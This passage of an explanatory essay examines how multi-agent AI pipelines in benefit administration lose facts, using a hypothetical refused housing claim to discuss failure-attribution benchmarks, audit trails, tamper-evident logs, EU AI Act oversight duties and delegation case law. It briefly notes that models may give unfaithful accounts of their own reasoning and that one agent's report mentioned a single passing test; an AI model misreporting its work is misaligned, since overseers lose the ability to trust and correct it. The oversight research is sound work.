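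In *TriEx*, each model explained its own move before making it, whereas Ms K's drafting subagent explained a refusal that other agents had already decided. The second arrangement is unlikely to produce more accurate explanations, but the poker results cannot show how much less accurate they would be.

### Finding the step that went wrong

After Ms K complains, the authority may want to know which part of the pipeline caused the refusal. Researchers call this failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for it, Who&When, which contains 184 records of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts identified the agent responsible for each failure and the step at which it made the decisive error.

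They defined a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success, and chose the earliest if there were several. In Ms K's case, the decisive error was leaving the remark out of the orchestrator's message to the calculating subagent. If the message had included it, the average would have come out at 1,650. The calculating subagent had received the exception, so it might also have saved her claim by asking whether any of the pay was back pay, but its failure to ask came later.

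Even experts found such judgements difficult. The three experts spent 84 hours on the annotations and were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers. The best automated method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for finding the step was right only 14.2% of the time.

*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIEF, a later system that does more than read the record from beginning to end. It turns the record into a diagram of which outputs fed into which later steps, works out what each part of the task should have achieved, then searches backwards for the origin of the error. In one example, which resembles Ms K's case, a search ignored a requirement that a place be within a five-minute walk, and it was unclear whether to blame the orchestrator or the agent that did the search.

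*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) examines handovers by checking whether an agent correctly used what it received, introduced a new error, passed on an old one or repaired it. The system would probably classify the drafting subagent's use of 1,850 as passing on an error. It might have more trouble with the orchestrator's omission, because it records no finding when an agent does not use a source.

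The table shows results on Who&When for methods without the correct answer to the task. The benchmark includes one system hand-designed by experts, with long records, and 126 systems generated by an algorithm, with records of at most ten steps.

| Method | Hand-designed: right agent | Hand-designed: right step | Generated: right agent | Generated: right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reads the whole record (2025) | 53.4% | 3.5% | 51.1% | 13.5% |
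| CHIEF | 72.4% | 29.3% | 68.8% | 45.6% |
| A newer model, Jev, reads the whole record | 50.0% | 24.1% | 64.3% | 50.0% |
| BLADE, using Jev | 58.6% | 31.0% | 66.7% | 54.0% |

The third row, from the *BLADE* study, suggests that better models account for much of the progress in finding the right step. Checking the handovers added another 4 to 7 percentage points. Finding the step is still harder than finding the agent, as *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports for every method it compared.

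An authority could not present a result like this as an established fact in a letter, because even the best of these methods identifies the wrong step more than two thirds of the time on the long records. Such results could still help managers who are looking for patterns, since errors about individual cases matter less for that purpose. Zhang and colleagues' methods all correctly identified which agent in the hand-designed system was most often at fault.

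These methods also start from a record that somebody already knows is a failure. Nobody at Ms K's authority knew that it had wrongly refused her. Unless she complains or an official checks the file, nobody has a reason to use these methods.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, make the more basic objection that reading a finished record cannot distinguish what caused a failure from what merely accompanied it. To establish a cause, they argue, researchers should restore the system to an earlier point, change only the suspected cause in the history that the agent receives, and let the system continue. Ms K's authority could restore its pipeline to the moment before the income calculation. It would then need to run the rest several times with the missing remark added and several times without it.

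A system restored from a saved state may not repeat its original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test system whose tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each one and continued. The restored run differed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases when the failure rate was 5%, and in 20 cases when it was 20%. The restored copies always agreed with each other, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. The saved states omitted the system's position in its sequence of random numbers, and when the researchers restored that too, every difference disappeared. Their test did not involve a language model, and an authority that uses a supplier's model may be unable to replay a run exactly.

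Ms K's case does not need such methods. Her pipeline exchanged only a few messages, so a reader of the trace can find the omission, and the scheme's formula shows that it changed the result. Her claim is against the authority, so she needs to know that it counted 600 that it should have left out, not whether the orchestrator or the calculating subagent deserves more blame.

### Don't human offices have the same problems?

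Large organisations have always divided decisions among many people. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible, a difficulty the political theorist Dennis Thompson described in 1980 as the problem of many hands. A clerk could have copied Ms K's three pay figures onto a form that had no space for remarks, and a colleague could have calculated 1,850 from the form. The law has never treated this division of labour as a failure to give reasons, and it would be odd to start just because programs do the work.

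But a human office has some protection against these losses. A colleague who wonders why March is so much higher than February can ask the clerk or open the paper file, which usually travels with the form. Ms K's calculating subagent had no file to open, and unless a developer had given it a way to send questions back, it could only work with the three figures.

There is some evidence that people are better than language models at passing on what they learn. In an earlier experiment, which Liu's followed, chains of people played unfamiliar video games and left messages for the next player. Those chains learned about as fast as individuals who could keep playing, whereas Liu's chains of language models learned more slowly than a single model. But Liu's agents faced a new version of the game each time and often needed several rounds to discover a rule, so the two results don't show that people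 would have done better at the same task.

Mistakes vary more among human clerks than within a single orchestrator. If twenty clerks handle an authority's claims, a few may routinely ignore remarks about back pay while the others consider them, and two neighbours comparing their letters might discover the difference. If one orchestrator handles every claim and tends to drop such remarks, most claimants with back pay will receive the same wrong result, which may look right because it is consistent.

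On the other hand, people settle many things in conversations that leave no record, and months later they may not remember what they told each other. If Ms K's authority kept the trace, it has a record of what its agents told each other.

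## What must an audit trail record?

The trace of Ms K's claim shows what each program received and sent, but not which of it mattered to the decision. The pay figures, the remark about back pay, her address and her landlord's name all appear as timestamped lines of text. A reader who knows the scheme will see that the remark about back pay should have decided her case, but other readers could easily miss it.

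A statement of reasons has to select from this material and explain what the authority concluded from it. For Ms K, it would have to state that the authority counted all of her March pay and explain why the exception did not apply. The trace contains no such explanation, because no person or program considered the exception and the remark together. The trace would still help her in court, because it can prove that the authority had no reason to count the 600.

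*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording what AI agents do, distinguishes influence from support. Information influences a result if it helped cause it, and supports a result if it is evidence that the result is right. For example, a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it. In Ms K's case, the message without the remark influenced the refusal but did not justify it, while her employer's letter supported the opposite result but had no influence. A log can help establish influence, but someone who knows the rules has to judge support.

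### The record for Ms K's claim

Some entries in an audit trail describe the system and stay the same for thousands of claims. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) concentrate on these in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*. In one of their hypothetical cases, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank needs to know which version of the model was running, its instructions and settings, who had approved it and whether anyone had made an emergency change. Organisations often have these details scattered across configuration files, developers' tools and emails. Ojewale and colleagues propose recording each approval or waiver as a separate entry, with its reasons and scope.

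The table combines entries of this kind with those that belong to Ms K's claim alone.

| Entry | What it holds for Ms K | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the system | Who allowed the pipeline to handle housing benefit, and under which power | Could the authority lawfully automate this work? |
| Models and settings | The exact version of each model on that day | How does the system behave in similar cases? |
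| Standing instructions | The text developers wrote for the orchestrator and subagents | Did the authority follow a policy that the scheme does not allow? |
| Documents received | Form, tenancy agreement, three payslips, employer's letter | What evidence did the authority have? |
| Rules retrieved | The limit, the three-month average and the exception, with their dates | Did it apply the right law? |
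| Messages to subagents | For the calculation: three pay figures and the rules, without the remark | Did it take the back pay into account? |
| Subagents' outputs | The remark in the second output, 1,850 in the fourth | What did it find, and on what evidence? |
| Items used and left out | The figures went to the calculation; the remark did not, and no reason appears | Are the stated reasons the genuine ones? |
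| Draft and human edits | The draft and the signed letter, which are identical | Who wrote the reasons? |
| Sign-off | The official's name and powers, what the official opened and for how long | Who decided, and was the decision solely automated? |
| Later explanations | The letter sent after her complaint, with its date | Did the authority add a reason afterwards? |

The messages to subagents matter most in Ms K's case. Without them, the authority could describe neither the procedure it "actually applied", which the CJEU requires, nor the "actual path of reasoning" in the Australian *Wingfoot* case. A log that stored only each subagent's answer would not show whether the orchestrator dropped the remark or the calculating subagent received it and ignored it.

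Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditable Agents* that if checking a rule requires information that none of the relevant entries contains, nobody can tell from the record whether the system followed the rule. Logging more events does not help if the new entries lack the same information. Suppose Ms K's authority required any remark qualifying a pay figure to reach the subagent that calculates income. Without the text of the messages, an auditor could not tell whether the pipeline had broken this rule in her case or in any other.

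The row for items left out is the hardest to fill, because the log records the message the orchestrator sends but not the remark it dropped. The authority could ask the orchestrator to explain each omission, but the answer would be generated text with the usual weaknesses of a model's account of itself. It would be safer to have ordinary software compare what one subagent returned with what the next one received and list whatever is missing. Most of these omissions would be harmless, such as leaving out Ms K's address when calculating her income, so a person would still have to decide which ones mattered.

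An audit trail must record more than the name of the person who signed off. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, organisations tend to offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. They need evidence of who reviewed the output, what that person had the power to decide, what should have made them intervene and who they could refer the case to. In Ms K's case, a list of the files the official opened would contain only the draft. Officials may reasonably dislike software that times them, but without it the authority would have little evidence to counter her argument that nobody took a meaningful part in the decision.

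### Following a sentence back to its evidence

A reviewer usually starts from a particular statement and wants to know what it is based on. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool of the same name for tracing this. The tool runs alongside an agent, copies its messages, tool calls and files, and groups them into steps and phases. It then adds labelled arrows to show which documents a step used, which results it produced, which later steps checked those results, and which claims the results support. The reviewer can begin with a sentence in the final report and follow the arrows back to the original records.

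The arrows from the sentence "your average income was 1,850" would lead to the calculation, then to the three pay figures and the payslips. The arrows from the assurance that the authority had taken the employer's letter into account should lead only to the list of documents. No arrow would link the remark extracted from that letter to the calculation, and a reviewer who noticed this might ask why.

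Kim and colleagues demonstrate the tool on two tasks. In one, an agent analysed air-quality data, and the graph linked the reported daily pattern to the source file through a plot, a failed script and its repair. In the other, an agent added a function to a software library. The first version passed the tests, and the agent checked only afterwards what should happen when a point on the route was missing. The final report mentioned one successful test run, but the graph showed which test had covered which behaviour. These demonstrations do not establish that reviewers find more mistakes with the graph than with a plain log.

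The tool copies the records mechanically, but a language model groups them and draws the arrows between them. Kim and colleagues warn that these groupings and arrows can be incomplete, unstable or wrong. The model might draw a "supports" arrow from the employer's letter to the refusal because the draft mentions the letter, and the graph would then make the false assurance more convincing. A reviewer therefore has to open the records behind the arrows that matter.

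An authority cannot yet rely on a supplier's test score to establish that an audit trail records enough. Wang and colleagues catalogued 25 benchmark entries and found none that evaluates the whole chain, from evidence and tool outputs through intermediate claims to the final answer and the correction of mistakes. Some benchmarks label which source supports a claim, and others label which agent caused a failure. A supplier could do well on any benchmark in the catalogue without showing that its traces would have revealed what happened to Ms K's remark. Wang and colleagues selected the works by following citations from 15 starting points, so a better benchmark may exist outside their catalogue.

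### A complete record can be false

Brandes asks what a record of one decision must contain for a stranger to be able to use it. The reader should be able to explain the decision, see what it may be relied on for, work it out again and challenge it. From these uses he derives ten questions:

- What did someone claim, and who claimed it?
- Why was the answer not already settled?
- What material did the decision rest on?
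- Who or what decided?
- Which rule applied, and how?
- What was the outcome, and where and for how long does it hold?
- What does the outcome not establish?
- What must stay true for it to hold?
- Can someone work out the decision again, and if not, which part is impossible to repeat?
- On what grounds, and where, can someone challenge it?

Ordinary logs rarely record what an outcome does not establish or how long it holds. Ms K was refused because of her pay from January to March, which does not establish that she earned too much in April. If her file contains only "refused, income above limit", a model handling her next claim may follow the earlier result, and the hint experiments suggest that it may not mention doing so.

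Brandes separates four properties of a record. A record conforms if it has the required fields and they agree with each other. It is adequate if its answers are specific enough to use, and it has fidelity if they are true. The fourth property, merits, is whether the decision was right. Software can check conformance, but a reader has to judge adequacy, and checking fidelity requires evidence from outside the record.

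To show how little a format check can detect, Brandes took three invented records and made 164 copies, each with one defect. The check rejected all 51 copies that lacked a required section but accepted the other 113, which had emptied fields or contradictions. It even accepted a record in which all 19 fields that answer the ten questions were blank. Brandes designed both the checks and the defects, so the results are not an estimate of how often a check would miss mistakes in practice.

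He then wrote a false record of a decision about how to label an item in a dataset, changing 15 values to make a split vote look unanimous. The record passed that check and three stricter ones he had added. Only a comparison with a log kept by someone else could have exposed it. Another record truthfully described a decision that misapplied its own rule. It passed too, but a careful reader could find the mistake by applying the rule to the listed evidence. A truthful record of Ms K's refusal would let a reader do the same, because it would list the exception, the employer's letter and the figure of 1,850 together.

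Brandes also examined real statements of reasons. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain why they remove or restrict content and to submit their explanations to a public database, which has a field for why the content breaks the rule. In 18 of 25 statements, each from a different platform, the platforms did not explain in any free text why the item fell under the rule. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. Another admitted copying the decision date into the field for the content's date so that it could upload the statement.

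A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked the grades, and 25 statements are very few in a database of more than 4.7 billion. But the examples show that a required field can be filled with uninformative text, and a subagent could write such text far more fluently than "VIDE". Brandes explicitly does not claim that a record meeting his requirements satisfies a duty to give reasons.

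### Protecting the record from changes

If Ms K sues, the authority will rely on a record that it kept itself. Nian and colleagues rank the protection of such records on four levels. At the first and lowest level, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At the second, the system lets people add entries but not delete or reorder them. The third links each entry to the one before it, and the fourth adds digital signatures that outsiders can check.

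The link is a fingerprint, a short code that software calculates from a text and that changes if the text changes. Entry *e*ᵢ has the fingerprint *h*ᵢ = H(*e*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁), where H is the function that produces the code and *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone adds the missing remark to the orchestrator's message after Ms K complains, that entry's fingerprint and all later ones change, so the record no longer matches the fingerprints originally stored.

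This protection adds very little delay. Nian and colleagues measured a system that intercepts an agent's tool calls, checks them against rules and writes signed, linked records. Across 1,000 calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. If Ms K's pipeline made 40 such calls, the total delay would be about a third of a second.

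The system was more reliable at recording which program carried out an action than at recording the chain of instructions behind it. That chain is the important part for Ms K, so her authority would have to ensure the system intercepts messages between agents as well as calls to outside software.

Signatures do not make a record complete or true. An authority that holds the signing key could rewrite the whole chain and sign it again, unless it had regularly deposited the latest fingerprint with an outside body such as an auditor. Even then, the fingerprints would protect only what the system recorded. Brandes cites a proof that a record written only by the audited party cannot establish that nothing is missing.

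Few existing systems offer even this much. Wang and colleagues found little reporting of tamper-evident traces in the work they surveyed. Nian and colleagues cite an automated scan of six prominent open-source agent projects, which produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. Most concerned tools that accept unchecked input from a model. Only 134 of the findings were in the scan's highest confidence tier. Nian and colleagues argue that an insecure system is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. This is plausible, but the scan did not measure the quality of records, and none of the projects was a benefits system.

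An authority without a log may still be able to work out which agent wrote which part of a text. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed between 82% and 87% of the text to the right agent. If an authority set this up in advance, it could show which subagent wrote the sentence about the employer's letter, but it could not recover a remark that never reached the final text.

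### What the law requires authorities to keep

The EU's AI Act requires logs, but mainly for purposes other than explaining individual decisions. *Article 12*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, not for benefit systems. Those contents include the input data that led to a match and the identities of the people who verified the result.

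A supplier could therefore argue that times, error messages and version numbers are enough. Ms K could reply that Article 12 requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system", and that a system for deciding claims is not traceable if nobody can see which facts it used. Her reading seems better, but the article does not explicitly require a record of those facts. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has issued a non-binding guide to record-keeping to help organisations until common European standards are ready.

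Organisations that use a high-risk system must keep its automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Suppliers must also keep logs for at least six months, according to *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, a copy of the rule published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Both duties cover only logs that the organisation controls, and other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can override them. For stand-alone systems such as Ms K's, the duties start in December 2027.

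Six months is longer than most deadlines for starting a challenge. In Germany, people normally have one month to object to a decision, or a year if the decision did not properly explain how to object. Limits are also short outside the EU, where the Act's minimum would not normally apply. England allows three months at most for judicial review, and the Australian statute allows 28 days, a period the court can extend.

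A dispute can easily last longer than six months. Suppose the authority refuses Ms K on 10 April, she objects on 8 May, and it rejects her objection in November. She can still go to court, but if the authority deletes its logs after six months, it will have erased the trace on 10 October. Mr Pintarich's tax letter was dated December 2014, and the appeal court ruled on it in 2018. Robodebt had been running for about four years when the Australian government agreed to the orders in Ms Amato's case.

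The retention period must suit the system's purpose, so Ms K could argue that an authority should keep a benefits system's logs for as long as people can dispute the system's decisions. The authority could avoid this argument by keeping the logs until the deadlines for disputes had passed and suspending deletion whenever someone complained.

German procedural law is even less specific. Huck points out that no statute there sets out which model versions, prompts, settings or other AI-related information an authority must document, or how to prepare them for a court. He fears that courts will in practice examine decisions involving AI less closely, contrary to the constitutional guarantee of effective judicial protection. He wants the legislature to add documentation duties and require authorities to disclose the system settings that shaped a decision.

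The gap may be smaller than this suggests, because Huck himself relies on the principle that an authority's file must be accurate, clear and complete. A court could hold that Ms K's file is incomplete without the orchestrator's messages. But an authority that had deleted them in good faith could reply that no rule required it to keep them, and the court would then have to decide who bears the consequences.

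The federal government says that AI-supported procedures must be traceable and documented on file, that it must be possible to give reasons for them, and that staff who use AI must check everything it generates. These general requirements appear in *Kriterien und Grenzen für den Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz bei Verwaltungsentscheidungen des Bundes* (2026), the government's answer of 27 August to questions from the opposition party AfD. The members of parliament also asked how people could have the AI-related basis of a decision reviewed. The government replied that the existing codes of administrative and court procedure apply.

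The answer does not specify which documents belong on the file. If Ms K's authority had filed the six documents she sent, the draft and the signed letter, it could have said it had documented her case, but none of these documents would show why it counted the back pay. The answer also concerns the federal administration, but a local authority handles her claim. The government referred to its guidelines on the use of AI, but Huck says the 2025 version offers little more than basic advice on writing prompts.

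### Would running the claim again help?

If an authority has no trace of how it decided Ms K's claim, it can't establish what happened by running the claim through the pipeline again. The orchestrator writes new instructions each time, and the supplier may have replaced the model since. Even if the new run includes the remark, the authority still won't know whether the run in April did.

Repeating the run several times can still reveal faults in the system. If the orchestrator drops such remarks in 30% of runs, the chance that ten new runs all keep the remark is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so the authority would almost certainly discover the fault. If the orchestrator drops them in only 2% of runs, all ten will keep the remark about 82% of the time, and the authority could present those runs as evidence that nothing is wrong. To test the same system, the authority needs the model versions, settings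 and instructions from the day of the refusal.

Some decisions can be worked out again without rerunning the model. Anyone with the payslips, the employer's letter and the scheme can subtract 600 from 5,550, divide by three and get 1,650. For a decision that depends on judgement, such as whether a letter is credible, Brandes would accept a record that clearly marks the part nobody can repeat. This is more honest than relying on a second run that happens to agree with the first.

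### Who holds the record, and who may read it?

Several organisations may each have part of Ms K's trace. The authority has her documents and the signed letter, the company that built the pipeline may store the messages, and another company may run the language model and keep its written working. Nian and colleagues consider such divided records normal in these systems. The AI Act's duties might not apply to the model's supplier if it neither provides nor uses the benefits system as a whole. An authority would therefore have to secure access to the other companies' records by contract before it handled any claims.

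Huck is also concerned about American cloud companies, which hold an estimated 70% of Germany's public data. Because US law can compel them to hand over data wherever they store it, he concludes that the state does not control an audit trail on their platforms. Foreign access alone would not prevent a German judge from reading Ms K's trace, so his argument from judicial protection seems overstated for a case like hers. Losing access to the trace is a more relevant danger. After the United States imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court in 2025, the court's prosecutor had his Microsoft account suspended, though Microsoft disputes that it made that decision on its own. An authority can reduce this risk by keeping its own copy of each trace.

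Keeping the whole trace creates a privacy problem, because it contains Ms K's pay and rent, her landlord's details and a record of what the official read. Wang and colleagues note that trimming a trace to protect people's privacy can remove what a later reviewer would need to check. They suggest that protecting only the trace's structure (which messages passed between which agents, and in what order) might be enough to detect deletions. In Ms K's case, the structure would prove that the orchestrator had sent the calculating subagent a message, but not that the message lacked the remark.

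The authority could solve part of the problem by deleting the payslips from the audit trail after a time and keeping only their fingerprints. If Ms K later produced the same files, a match would prove that the authority had received them. She has no copies of the messages between subagents, so the authority would have to keep those for longer and restrict who can read them.

Trade secrets should cause Ms K less difficulty than they caused the people who challenged credit scores. A supplier may want to keep its standing instructions secret, but the message that left out the remark consists mainly of her own pay figures and the scheme's public rules, which the supplier has little commercial interest in hiding.

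Volume would remain a problem even if everyone agreed to full disclosure. If one trace runs to 40 pages and the authority decides 20,000 claims a year, it will store 800,000 pages a year. Storing them is cheap, but Kim and colleagues point out that reconstructing what supports a conclusion takes more work as the session gets longer and more complex. Ms K needs only two entries from her 40 pages, the output that contained the remark and the message that omitted it. She would know to look for those two only if she already suspected the back pay.

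## Can an official's signature supply the reasons?

An audit trail helps Ms K only after something has gone wrong, whereas the official who signed the refusal could have stopped it before it went out. Governments that test AI agents rely heavily on sign-off, in which an official approves what a system has prepared. This approval can make a program's proposal the authority's decision, but it is less clear that it also makes the program's explanation the authority's reasons.

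### What officials do in current systems

The 20 German pilots belong to a programme called the Agentic AI Hub. According to DigitalService's *Agentic AI Hub*, a page from the federal government's digital services company, the aim is to have autonomous systems review requests, analyse documents and prepare proposed decisions. Nine start-ups supplied the products, and 19 municipalities tried them out. BMDS sorts the products into three levels of autonomy:

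| Level | What the system does | Example from the pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive assistant | Turns an input into an output, as instructed | Minutes of meetings in Bielefeld |
| Guided agent | Plans and carries out intermediate steps with tools such as databases, within fixed limits | Housing benefit applications in Nettetal |
| Highly autonomous system | Pursues a goal by itself, with access to read and change data, and works around errors | Applications for help with care costs in the district of Borken |

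Officials kept the final decision at every level. The housing benefit product requires a "four-eyes" check, which normally means two people look at each case.

The evaluation mostly measured speed, use and satisfaction. With one product for care applications, work per application fell from 260 minutes to 180, and total processing time fell from 85 days to 47. In 15 of 18 pilots, caseworkers said they felt confident using the system.

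The results from Borken are more informative because they include accuracy. The system separated, named and classified documents with 76.7% accuracy, and assessed applicants' assets, a more complex task, with 60% accuracy. The target was over 90%. BMDS attributes the shortfall to the volume and complexity of the material and recommends longer pilots.

The evaluation did not measure how many of these mistakes officials caught. If 60% accuracy means that 40 in 100 asset assessments were wrong, and officials corrected nine out of ten, four applicants in 100 would still get a wrong assessment. If officials corrected only half, 20 would. BMDS recommends training against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions without thinking. It also says its communications strategy resolved press concerns about this bias, although the evaluation contains no figures that show whether those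 concerns were justified.

Two AfD members of parliament raised the same issue in *Agentische KI und vollständige Verwaltungsentscheidungsprozesse in der Bundesverwaltung* (Jünger and Rupp, 2026), asking how the government ensures that the human in the loop does more than confirm a result the AI has already settled in practice.

Nevada's employment department planned to cut the time for a ruling on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes. In Pasquale's account, a Google AI service would analyse hearing transcripts and evidence and recommend whether to approve, deny or modify a claim. A referee, the official who rules on the appeal, would then sign or revise the recommendation. If the referee revised it, the department would investigate the discrepancy, so even a conscientious referee would find it easier to sign.

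Five minutes is very little time to check such a recommendation. A referee reading 250 words a minute could read 1,250 words in that time, but an hour of speech runs to about 9,000. A referee who had conducted the hearing would need to read less, but might not notice an error in the transcript. Pasquale also cites experts who warn that a Nevada court cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's, so a claimant might not be able to get a mistake corrected after the referee had signed the recommendation.

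In the UK, the Home Office has tested two AI tools for asylum caseworkers, one that summarises interviews and one that searches policy documents. Neither is an agent pipeline that proposes a decision. In the Home Office's evaluation, published in 2025, 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview transcript. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) examines the tools under public law, human rights law, data protection law and the public sector equality duty. The public law issue is how far a decision-maker may rely on other people's work, which courts had to settle long before computers did any of that work.

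### Acting through other people

The leading English case is *Carltona*, decided by the Court of Appeal in 1943. During the war, a senior civil servant in a government department decided to requisition a food company's factory. The company objected that the people Parliament had given the power to had never considered the matter.

The company lost. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers have too many functions to attend to each one personally, so Parliament must expect officials to act for them. In law, the official's decision is the minister's decision. The minister answers to Parliament for it, and must also answer if the official chosen was too junior for the job.

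The *Carltona* principle has limits. In 2020, the UK Supreme Court held that it did not allow a junior minister to make a 1973 order detaining the Northern Irish politician Gerry Adams, because the legislation required the Secretary of State to consider such orders personally. The order was therefore invalid.

Sales's doubt about extending the *Carltona* principle to software seems justified. Lord Greene had in mind a responsible official who considers the case in the minister's place, so *Carltona* changes who may consider it but still requires someone to do so. A supporter of automation could correctly point out that a minister can answer to Parliament for choosing a bad pipeline just as well as for choosing a bad official, but that accountability does not meet this requirement.

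The principle would not cover Ms K's claim in any case, because a local authority handles it. In England, the Local Government Act 1972 allows a council to delegate its functions to a committee, an officer or another council. The list does not include software, so an officer must take the decision unless other legislation allows automation. The officer may use a program for help.

If Ms K's official held this delegated power, the signature does much to make the refusal attributable. It can do this even when the official gave the decision very little thought, because authorities and courts presume that officials have done their jobs. That presumption concerns who made the decision and does not give Ms K the reasons for it.

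### How much of the file must the decision-maker know?

Australian courts have examined this most closely in cases where legislation gave a decision to a minister personally. *Tickner v Chapman* (1995) concerned a proposed bridge to Hindmarsh Island in South Australia. Aboriginal women objected that the area was sacred to them, but their traditions did not allow them to tell men why. They put their reasons in envelopes that only women were to read. The minister, a man, left a female adviser to read them and banned the bridge.

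The legislation required the minister to consider the representations people had made, and the Federal Court of Australia held that he had not done so. Justice Burchett said a minister may have help finding out what the documents contain but must evaluate them himself. Justice Kiefel explained that a minister who reads only a summary is considering "someone else's view of them".

In *Carrascalao* (2017), the minister had the documents but spent at most 43 minutes on two men's cases before personally cancelling their visas. Pasquale puts the material at over 700 pages, so the minister would have had to read more than 16 pages a minute. The Federal Court concluded that the minister could not have given the cases proper consideration.

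Pasquale uses these rulings to argue that a decision-maker who signs a statement of reasons composed by a language model has not thereby considered the case, even though the statement may be the main document a court later sees. He accepts that making a minister read every page would be excessive, but he wants the minister to consider the core arguments and anything that could decide the case, without leaving them to an assistant or a machine. If there are too many cases for that, he thinks the government should appoint more decision-makers or parliament should let more people decide.

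Ms K's authority would reply that her scheme does not require a minister, or anyone else in particular, to consider her documents. This is a good answer to *Tickner*, but it does not address *Peko-Wallsend*, a 1986 High Court of Australia ruling that is closer to her case.

A commissioner recommended giving land in the Northern Territory to its traditional Aboriginal owners. His report greatly understated the harm to a mining company because it did not mention that the company's uranium deposit was on that land. The company had explained this in letters to earlier ministers, but the department left it out of its summary for the minister who made the decision. The High Court held that the legislation required the minister to consider the harm using the most current information available to him, including what was in his department's files. He could rely on a summary, but if it omitted a fact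 he had to consider, his decision was unlawful even if he did not know about the omission.

The orchestrator's message to the calculating subagent was a defective summary of this kind, and so was the draft letter. The letter from Ms K's employer was in the authority's own file, and the scheme made back pay relevant. On the reasoning in *Peko-Wallsend*, the authority could not defend the refusal by relying on the official's ignorance. By signing, the official made the pipeline's omission the authority's own, which helps Ms K win her case. But the signature does not give her reasons, because an official who does not know about a fact cannot explain why it made no difference.

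### Inquiring into the system

English law has a related duty that applies to authorities generally. It comes from *Tameside*, a 1976 House of Lords decision. A council had agreed to replace its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, with non-selective comprehensive schools. After a local election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools and had little time to select pupils for the next school year. The education secretary doubted that it could manage this because teachers were threatening not to cooperate. He considered the council's decision unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the original plan.

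Huq explains that Lord Diplock, in reviewing that order, asked whether the education secretary had asked himself the right question and had taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The right question was whether it was unreasonable for the council to go ahead. The education secretary knew about the teachers' threat, but he had not established whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without the teachers. The House of Lords ruled against him.

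Courts apply this duty with restraint. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a dispute about where to rebury King Richard III, the High Court held that it is mainly for the authority to decide what to look into and how far. Missing information makes a decision unlawful only if the information was so central that deciding without it was irrational.

Huq argues that this duty can extend to the AI system itself, because an official who trusts a recommendation is also trusting the system's training data, design and testing. Information about them may therefore be central to a rational decision. *AI in local decision making*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, similarly warns councils that they may struggle to defend a decision if they cannot explain where the key inputs came from or how good they are.

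This argument is persuasive, especially when an authority already has bad test results. A council that knew its system had assessed assets with only 60% accuracy could hardly call it reasonable to sign those assessments unchecked. Another council should not be in a stronger position merely because it never tested its system and so knew less.

For Ms K, though, the ordinary *Tameside* duty may be more useful than Huq's extension of it. The authority needed to know which of her payments counted, and that information was in an envelope she had sent. Good test results might satisfy a court that the authority had looked into its system properly, even though nobody had looked into her pay. Like an audit, they could justify trusting the figure of 1,850, but she would still not learn from them which payments it included.

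Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limitations, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override it or stop the system. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties also begin in December 2027.

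Article 14 ensures that an official can intervene in a case, but does not require the official to investigate each one. Ms K's authority could train its staff, provide a clearly visible button for rejecting a draft and still have an official sign the draft after ten seconds. The UK's test of meaningful human involvement in Article 22A depends more directly on what the person did in the individual case.

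Jünger and Rupp recount an earlier answer in which the German government said that sufficient human oversight under Article 14 would help determine whether AI could ever carry out a complete administrative decision. The other factors included a legal basis for processing the data, the effect on fundamental rights and whether people could trace how a decision was reached.

### Do reviewers catch wrong recommendations?

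The legal value of an official's sign-off depends partly on whether the official notices mistakes. Some of the clearest evidence comes from a 2023 experiment led by Thomas Dratsch, in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
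|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

These trained professionals could see the full image, and a wrong suggestion still misled even the most experienced group more than half the time. Averaging three payslips takes less judgement than reading a mammogram, so officials may well do better with a claim like Ms K's, but her official had only the draft to look at.

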